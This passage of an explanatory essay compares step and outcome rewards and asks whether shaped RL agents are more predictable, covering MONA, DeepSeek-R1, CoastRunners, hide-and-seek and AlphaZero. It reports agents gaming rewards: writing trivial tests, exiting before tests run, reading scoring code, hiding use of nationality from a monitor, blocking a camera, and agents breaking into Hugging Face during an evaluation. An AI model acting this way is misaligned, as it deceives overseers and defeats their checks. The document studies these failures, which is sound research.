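| Human labels for correctness | A step that looks valid to the labeller | Standards of valid reasoning, and mistakes in applying them |
| Human labels for usefulness | A step that fits a plan the labeller can imagine | Much of the route |
| Formal proof checker | A step that follows logically | The rules of logic and the translation into formal language |
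| Sampled continuations | A step from which the model often succeeds | The check on the final answer |
| Points taken from a reference solution | A step that reaches the next point | The route itself, as far as the points determine it |

How the score is converted into a reward also matters. Suppose the reward for each step is the change in the estimated chance of success, so a step that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 earns 0.25. If the final estimate is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every correct solution that starts from 0.5 earns 0.5 in total, whatever steps it takes. This scheme is potential-based shaping without discounting. If the reward for each step is instead the estimate itself, ten mediocre steps at 0.5 earn 5 in total and three excellent steps at 0.9 earn only 2.7, so the model can earn more by padding its solutions.

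### Results in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared step feedback with outcome feedback on school-level word problems. Outcome feedback was enough to make final answers accurate, and it needed fewer labels. Step feedback, or something that approximated it, helped make the reasoning sound. Their best results lowered the rate of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. They generally recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and step feedback elsewhere.

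Lightman and colleagues moved to competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In one experiment, they trained several graders on the same solutions and changed only the labels. Some graders learned from step labels, which a larger grader supplied. Others learned only whether the whole solution was right, as judged by either the larger grader or a check of the final answer. Step labels produced better graders at every amount of data. The final-answer check produced the worst, partly because it also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think their set of problems probably exaggerates this weakness, so they consider the larger grader's whole-solution labels the more relevant comparison.

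With human step labels and a larger model, the grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, a figure that *TextualVerifier* (2025) also cites. A grader trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Both graders chose among many finished solutions, and Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver on their scores. Choosing among finished solutions is easier than providing a reward, because training pushes the solver toward whatever the grader scores highly. The solver can then learn to exploit grading errors that would rarely matter when ranking ordinary solutions.

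Later work made step labels easier to produce. According to *LeanPRM*, OmegaPRM used tree search to produce labels like Math-Shepherd's on a larger scale, and RL Tango trained the step grader on outcome rewards. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard datasets, and do worse than models that write a critique of each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model can learn to game a learned step grader, a weakness that rule-based checks of the outcome had removed.

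### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on outcome rewards for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without worked examples of reasoning. The rewards came from fixed rules, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. One rule checked the answer by matching it with the known solution or running the code, and another checked that the reasoning appeared between the required markers. R1-Zero became a strong reasoner even though neither rule assessed how it reasoned.

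The developers had also tried step rewards and given them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a learned grader also made reward hacking more likely, and retraining it took extra resources and complicated the process. They did find such graders useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had tested them.

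R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. Training did not discourage this, because an unreadable solution with the right answer received the same reward as a clear one. For R1, the developers started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, more human style. They also added a reward for using one language consistently, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

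The language reward is a small example of trading capability for readability, but it influences how the model expresses its reasoning and doesn't favor any method of solving a problem. Rewarding how a model's reasoning looks can also make that reasoning less informative, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI keeps its graders from seeing the model's reasoning.

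### What the base model could already do

A language model trained without step rewards still relies on human ways of solving problems, because it learned them from human text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether training on outcome rewards adds anything to these methods. They compared models before and after such training, allowing each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many and often more. They concluded that training had mostly reduced the number of attempts the models needed to find solutions they could already produce.

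A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. If training also makes the model abandon approaches that rarely work, it may no longer solve the few problems that require them.

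Other researchers dispute the conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. A weak model given hundreds of attempts can also reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. The dispute concerns what outcome training has achieved so far. AlphaGo's successors surpassed human play by training over millions of games without human examples, and neither side has run a comparable experiment on language models without human text.

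### Long agent tasks

Interest in step rewards has returned as developers train models to act as agents, for example by operating a computer or working on software for hours. Outcome rewards are especially sparse in such tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that the useful signal in the reward shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. In one simulated task, a single success took more than 12 million attempts.

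Its remedy is to reward the model for reaching "reasoning points", intermediate results that contain everything needed to continue. A language model extracts these points from a solution by a person or another reliable source. Because they come from one particular solution, they can build the designer's route into the reward. Rewarding a result that only one method needs would favour that method, though rewarding a number that every solution has to compute restricts the model very little. The experiments used synthetic arithmetic, matrix and word problems, where the appropriate intermediate results are fairly clear.

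In many agent tasks it is much less clear. A mathematical step is right or wrong, but opening a particular file may turn out to be helpful or a waste of time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that graders for agents therefore have to estimate the quality of an action from eventual outcomes. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) lets its grader see how the environment responded to the action. It gives step t the reward

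o + (r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) / m

where o is the outcome reward and the r's are m separate verdicts on the step. *OpenClaw-RL* cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which step and outcome rewards together consistently outperformed outcome rewards alone for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code. Its own experiments also found step rewards helpful in long tasks. The sum isn't a difference in potentials, however, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. The faster learning could come with a lower final limit.

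The best reward also depends on the model. *The Horizon Gap* describes experiments with agents that use software tools. Smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger models learned faster with simpler dense rewards. This fits what Sorg and colleagues found for planners, where a more detailed reward from the designer compensated for the agent's limits. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that step rewards make reasoning more reliable and coherent, but are harder to design, require more computation and remain vulnerable to hacking.

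### How MONA works

Most of this work uses step rewards to make models more capable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead used them in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to make a model's plans understandable, and accepted that it might become less capable. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the goal as agents "whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict". MONA is therefore the most direct test of the trade-off between predictability and capability.

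An ordinary agent maximises its whole return, even if its steps earn rewards of their own. It may therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. MONA removes the later rewards from the sum and replaces them with an overseer's opinion. In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

r<sup>I</sup>(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a)

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup>, the approval, is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. To train an agent this way, a developer cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the pieces. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step.

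Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. It constrains the agent much more than potentials do, as the earlier example of the 3-step shortcut and the designer's 6-step route shows. Suppose the designer approves of each step according to how valuable she thinks the next state is. She correctly values the first state on her own route at 6.56, which gives 5.90 after discounting. She has never considered the shortcut and values its first state at 1, which gives 0.90, so the agent takes her route. If it stumbles onto the shortcut and reaches the goal, only the last step gets credit for the reward of 10, so the agent never learns that the first step was good. Experience eventually overrides the designer's estimate with potentials, but it can't under MONA.

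The limit on the agent's performance depends on the overseer's foresight, not on her skill at the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true value of continuing optimally, the MONA agent is optimal. If approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the step, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, because it picks the best next step at every point. A developer can also let the agent optimise over several steps before relying on approval. In the example, an agent that looks three steps ahead reaches the goal within its horizon and finds the shortcut.

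### Writing tests and judging loans

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could gain reward by preparing a trick in advance. In each, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same step rewards.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. Apart from small penalties, the reward was the share of the tests that the program passed, plus up to 0.1 for the test grade. Correct and thorough tests followed by a program that passed six of them would earn 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, while ten correct but trivial tests and a program that passed them all would earn 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

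After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the training reward, but better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The results include all ten runs of each method. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement on problems it could already solve.

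In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

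The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to write more favourable summaries for Welsh applicants, whom the data favoured, than for English applicants with the same finances. When the researchers switched only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect its score.

The ordinary agent hid its use of nationality even in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so it explored subtler signals instead. A developer therefore can't count on removing such a penalty to make the model's reasoning open.

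### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the first one going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push both boxes into the hole.

Approval came from the value estimates of a policy that did the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent completed the task less reliably, but even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. They also started one set of runs from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained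 it to stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from data the original team released for a neural-network version. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

In all three environments, the ordinary agents earned the same step rewards as the MONA agents and still hacked. Step rewards kept agents to a route that the overseer would recognise only when the agents earned no credit for what happened later.

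### What the approval depends on

In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) questioned the programming result. He argued that if the grader rewards only correctness, trivial tests earn as much as thorough ones, so MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests but creates no incentive to write good ones. Lindner agreed that the grader probably also gave higher scores to fuller tests, despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason the model trained with MONA did not learn to write trivial ones. The team had not tried a grader that scored only correctness. Lindner argued that a human overseer would have a similar vague preference for sensible-looking tests, and added that ordinary training with the same grader had still produced trivial tests.

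MONA also leaves an agent free to cheat within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. An agent can also manipulate approval. Filan describes an argument by Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and a reader imagines how the book will turn out. If she imagines it wrongly, she may approve of a paragraph that leads to a book she would not want. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent still has a reason to influence the approval of its current step, but it no longer has a reason to influence later rewards.

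They warn especially against basing approval on results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, so the hacking returned even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step rewards like Math-Shepherd's. Because these rewards are estimated from results, they contain little of the overseer's idea of a good solution and don't keep the agent to plans she understands.

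Their list of ways to produce approval runs roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well she could finish the task from there | Only steps that would help her own plan |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Plans she can follow but might not have devised |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Plans the predictor understands, including hacks it doesn't report |
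| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and sees the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge her into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Whatever earns reward in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. They did not measure how safety and capability change across the whole list.

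### What MONA gives up

In these experiments, MONA agents lost almost none of the performance that the designers wanted. Ordinary agents earned their additional reward by writing trivial tests, using nationality and blocking a camera, and the MONA agent was better at the programming task. But Farquhar and colleagues chose environments in which planning ahead would lead to reward hacking. The experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose in a task where planning ahead leads to a better solution that the overseer doesn't understand.

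Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to make agents less capable. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. They did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose failures they considered mostly detectable and limited in harm.

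A longer horizon should recover some of the lost capability but also give the agent more opportunities to hack. This pattern has exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. In Camera Dropbox, the safe horizon was longer when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A developer usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they can't determine the safe horizon in advance.

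The grid experiments also relied on approval from a policy that already knew the intended solution. Real overseers have no such policy. Heath replaced it with two simple learned models, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails so often has little opportunity to hack. It is also weak evidence that learned approval reduces capability, because the run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath mostly ran each configuration only once.

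## Whether shaped agents are in fact more predictable

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to make an agent's plans predictable, but their experiments counted reward hacks without testing whether people could predict the agent's behaviour. Most of the evidence on shaping has the same limitation. Researchers measure an agent's performance, then infer from the reward whether a person could have foreseen what it did.

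### Four things to predict

Before training a robot vacuum, its designer could try to predict its route, whether it will reach the dock, how much its behaviour would change if she retrained it, and how it will fail if it fails. Shaping affects each of these differently.

Shaping has the best chance of making an agent more predictable in how it does a task. A large enough direct reward can hold the agent to the designer's way of doing it, as with the height of Jeon and colleagues' humanoid robot, but the designer still has to work out which behaviour earns the most reward.

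Shaping can make the result more certain if the agent might otherwise never succeed during training, or less certain if the agent can keep collecting intermediate rewards without completing the task.

Two training runs with the same reward can produce different agents, because networks start from random settings and agents explore partly at random. Intermediate rewards could reduce this variation by pushing every run in the same direction from the start, whereas what a sparse-reward agent learns depends on which success it first finds by chance. The evidence is mixed. Vasan and colleagues' robot arm varied most between runs with the sparsest reward, but direct shaping made the humanoid's overall score only slightly more repeatable.

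Low variation also doesn't mean that anyone foresaw the behaviour. If ten training runs all produce a vacuum that shuttles back and forth, a designer who has watched one can predict the other nine, but the low variation didn't help her predict the first. Being able to predict the rest after watching one may be enough if she can watch the agent in a simulator before releasing it.

Shaping is most likely to make failures harder to predict, because each added reward gives the agent something else to collect instead of doing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. It proves that, when the agent can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping is safe because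 it keeps the true objective's ranking. If an added reward changes that ranking, some change in behaviour will raise the shaped return and lower the true one, though a learning agent may never find it, or the designer may find it first.

### The boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

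The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The researchers correctly expected a high score, but they were wrong about the route and the result. Someone who knew where the targets were and how quickly they came back could have compared the scores available in the lagoon and on the full course in advance, using the same kind of sum that explains the circling bicycle. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, saw the behaviour as violating the engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable.

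Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This is a fair description of their effect, but the targets were the game's own scoring system, made for human players who mostly want to finish the race anyway. OpenAI did not write them to guide a learning agent. The post also includes no agent rewarded only for finishing, and such an agent might never have learned to race.

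### Larger networks, different behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They used four simulations: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true objective and trained agents on flawed versions of it, nine in all. They varied the agents' network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and scored every agent on the true objective.

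| Simulation | Flaw in the training reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | – |
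| COVID-19 | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic simulations, self-driving cars had to join a busy highway from a ramp. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp. For example, nine cars at 30 metres per second and one at a standstill average 27, which is more than if all ten moved at 25. But the cars stuck on the ramp made the average journey longer.

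Anyone who had watched only the small networks would probably have expected larger ones to merge more smoothly. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending a trend from weaker agents is not enough to catch reward hacking. Checking that the two rewards were positively correlated would not have been enough either, because they were in most of the cases, including some where the agents hacked the reward.

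Training time and precision of control mattered as well as size. In Riverraid, the agent trained with too little weight on smooth movement improved on the true objective at first, then got worse as training continued. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the training reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually from a smaller network, and had it flag policies that acted very differently. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Across five tasks, the three detectors they report did so between 45% and 89% of the time, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

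Not every flawed reward did harm. One Riverraid reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Agents with larger networks survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored more. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the simulation kept running.

The results show that an agent's response to a dense reward can change abruptly as the agent becomes more capable. They don't show how often ordinary designers run into this, because Pan and colleagues chose flawed rewards on purpose. Their rewards also replaced the true objective, whereas shaping adds to it. The researchers didn't train any agents on a sparse reward for comparison.

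Later researchers found a more gradual decline in language models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites a 2022 study of optimisation pressure by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained models to score well with a learned grader and then scored them with a larger grader that stood in for human judgement. As training went on, the larger grader's score rose and then fell along a smooth curve. A developer who knows such a curve can estimate when the results will start to get worse, but can't predict what the model will write to score well with the first grader.

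### Surprises in hide-and-seek

Designers can be just as surprised when they reward no intermediate steps. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers had to stand still so that the hiders could prepare, and neither team earned anything.

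This reward is not sparse, because it arrives at almost every step of the main game. But it contains no idea of how to hide or seek. The arena held boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place, and no reward depended on using them. The agents went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters out of boxes.
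3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Some 10 million episodes later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents push themselves along with their feet off the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. OpenAI says in its post on the project that its researchers did not know the environment supported some of these strategies. Packt Hub reports that hiders also abused the physics of contact to remove ramps from the arena, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right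 angle.

The progression was fairly repeatable across three training runs, as long as the arena and the teams varied enough between episodes. With one hider, one seeker and no walls, the agents reached only two stages. Someone who had seen the first run could therefore have predicted much of the next, but only under similar conditions.

Box surfing served the purpose of the game because it helped the seekers find the hiders, whereas the boat's surprising behaviour defeated its designers' purpose. In rare cases, however, hiders ran away endlessly with a box, which kept them hidden but ruined the game. Baker and colleagues prevented this with a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the arena. The penalty made the agents more predictable in one respect without favouring any particular way to hide.

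The researchers also tried to influence where the hiders built their shelters. In one version of the game, the hiders earned extra reward for eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while all of them were hidden. They learned to build around the food, as intended. In another version, the food kept reappearing in different places within a central square. The hiders enclosed the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's. In a slightly harder case, with sides a quarter as long, the same kind of reward had no visible effect, and the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

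In a third version, the hiders' only task was to keep the seekers away from 50 pieces of food. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers call this "completely surprising". They had correctly predicted that the hiders would learn to protect the food, but not how they would do it.

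### Recent coding and agent tasks

Developers often reward language models for writing code that passes a set of tests, which code can sometimes do without solving the problem. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that one of their models had learned during such training to make the program exit before all the tests had run, which the training environment counted as a pass. A reward that depends only on the outcome can therefore still lead to behavior the designers did not intend.

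How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the task. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a set of software tasks. METR thought a likely reason was that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. If so, a developer can predict where cheating is likely without knowing what form it will take. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of a later METR report, at least 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, including access to hidden tests.

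*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. It is not clear which training rewards, if any, had encouraged this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this is one of the questions that METR wants independent investigators to answer.

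These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether step rewards would have made the models easier to predict, but they show that rewarding only the outcome allows unexpected failures whenever a program can influence how its result is judged.

### What people can learn from AlphaZero afterwards

People may still be able to understand an agent's behaviour after training, even if nobody predicted it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They took positions from human games, calculated quantities such as how freely each side's pieces could move, and tried to predict each quantity from the network's internal activity with a linear formula. If the formula also works on new positions, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

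Many concepts passed this test. The formula accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall scores for the positions. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this method finds only correlations, so AlphaZero may not use a concept even if its network contains the information.

They also tested how well the number of pieces on each side predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. As training progressed, the weight of each type of piece approached the value that chess players usually give it. AlphaZero earned no reward for capturing a queen, but it learned that having one makes a win more likely. A chess player could have predicted this before training, because it follows from the game. An agent's route to its goal can therefore be partly predictable even when its reward is sparse.

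McGrath and colleagues repeated the training. In two runs, the network developed human concepts in much the same way. Its openings were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move, Black usually replies by moving the other knight to f6 or a pawn to a6. Four runs of AlphaZero gave these replies the following probabilities before any search:

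| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory. Nobody could have predicted from the reward which one the agent would favor in a given run, but the choice hardly affects the result. In a case like this, a tiny bonus for one reply could make the agent's choice more predictable with almost no loss of capability.

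AlphaZero's behaviour also changed abruptly. For the first 25,000 of a million training steps, the network gave most opening moves similar probabilities. By 60,000 steps, it had settled on many of the standard openings. Sudden changes like those Pan and colleagues observed can therefore happen without a flawed reward, although in AlphaZero they made the agent better at its true objective.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who worked on the study, examined games that earlier and later versions of AlphaZero played against each other. Before seeing the other results, he noticed that the version after 16,000 training steps often misjudged the value of pieces, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety. This broadly matched the researchers' finding about the order in which those concepts came to affect AlphaZero's value estimates. An expert could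 describe how AlphaZero played after studying its games, but that is easier than predicting its play before training.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) went further and tried to teach people concepts that AlphaZero had discovered on its own. The researchers used positions where two strong versions of the program chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They treated a pattern in the network's activity as a candidate concept if it was stronger throughout the preferred line.

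Schut and colleagues first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it. They kept a concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did. This left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

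Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in other examples, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

The grandmasters scored by finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, so the study comes close to testing whether people can predict its play. It suggests that people can get better with practice at predicting even a sparse-reward agent. But the players were looking for the best move, not trying to predict AlphaZero. A before-and-after comparison of four people also can't rule out that some of the improvement came from getting used to the puzzles. Schut and colleagues also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the rest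 of AlphaZero's knowledge may be much harder to learn.

### What a direct test would measure

The claim that people can predict shaped agents better than sparse-reward agents is still an assumption. Researchers have measured how closely a robot keeps to its designers' chosen height, how much training runs differ, how often agents hack rewards, and how well experts can find AlphaZero's moves, but none of these studies asked people to predict the behavior of both kinds of agent before training and compared their errors. Stories about surprising agents can't settle the question, because people are more likely to report surprising behavior than behavior they expected.

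A direct test could use a task with several routes, such as the vacuum's hallway and the gap under the table. Researchers would train one group of agents on a sparse reward, a second with potential-based shaping and a third with direct bonuses, using the same algorithm and amount of training. Before training, forecasters who knew the task and the reward would estimate the probability of each route and of success, predict how much the runs would differ, and list the failures they expected.

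The researchers could score each probability by its squared error. A forecaster who gives the hallway an 80% chance would score 0.04 if the vacuum takes it and 0.64 if it doesn't. They could also count how many of the failures that occurred were on the forecaster's list. They would also need a group of forecasters who knew the task but not the reward, because knowledge of the task can be enough for some predictions, as AlphaZero's piece values show. Only the difference between the two groups would show how much knowing the reward helped.

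Three or four training runs would be too few. If three runs all take the same route, the true share of runs that take it could still be as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level. If 30 runs all took the same route, the share would be at least 90% at the same confidence level. The comparison should also be between agents with similar true performance, since a vacuum that never moves is perfectly predictable.

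According to the theory, once the agents have trained long enough, forecasters should predict their routes no better with potential-based shaping than with a sparse reward. Direct bonuses should help forecasters if they can work out which route earns the most reward. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with larger networks and longer training. If the forecasters lost their advantage as the agents became more capable, shaping would make behaviour predictable only in agents too weak to find a better way to earn the reward.

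## Whether alignment should accept the ceiling

Nobody has yet run that test, so a developer has to choose how to reward an agent without knowing how much more predictable intermediate rewards will make it. Alignment writers have argued about this choice mostly on internet forums. On 5 May 2024, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong, *Does reducing the amount of RL* [reinforcement learning] *for a given capability level make AI safer?*

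Leong had heard that much of the danger of powerful AI comes from RL, because it strengthens any method that works for the model, including deceiving people or gaining power. If so, a developer who needs a certain level of capability might be safer getting it another way, such as by training the model to imitate people. But this could backfire, because once developers knew how to reach that level with less RL, somebody could add the RL back and get a more capable system than before.

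### The walker and the mountain

The forum writer porby answered by comparing two ways to train a simulated two-legged walker. In the first, the walker earns nothing until it has climbed a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. In the second, it earns a reward at every step, and the reward is so detailed that even a slightly misplaced toe changes it. The second walker learns more easily, but far fewer ways of moving satisfy its reward.

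If the first walker somehow succeeded, porby would not expect it to move like the second, or necessarily to walk at all. It might exploit an error in the simulated physics to launch itself across the map. Porby thinks the risk depends on how much freedom the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, has to find methods the designer did not intend. Banning RL would target the wrong thing, because a developer can write an RL reward that has the same effect as training on correct examples.

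However, porby doubted that anyone could train the first walker. If it needed 30,000 half-metre steps and stayed upright on 99.9% of them, it would reach the mountain about once in ten trillion attempts, and an untrained walker falls far more often than once in a thousand steps. According to porby, every impressive result with a sparse reward has depended on some other source of structure, such as a good model of the world, which also narrows the search. Porby therefore concluded that RL, as people can use it in practice, usually adds too little uncertainty to justify a ban.

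The comparison makes the dense reward look safer than dense rewards usually are, because porby's designer has considered every detail, including the toes. A less careful designer might reward the walker for moving east without penalising it for moving back. The walker could then collect reward by rocking back and forth, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. Frequent rewards restrict an agent only if few kinds of behaviour score well, and the designer has to know which kinds those are.

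### Structured enough to train

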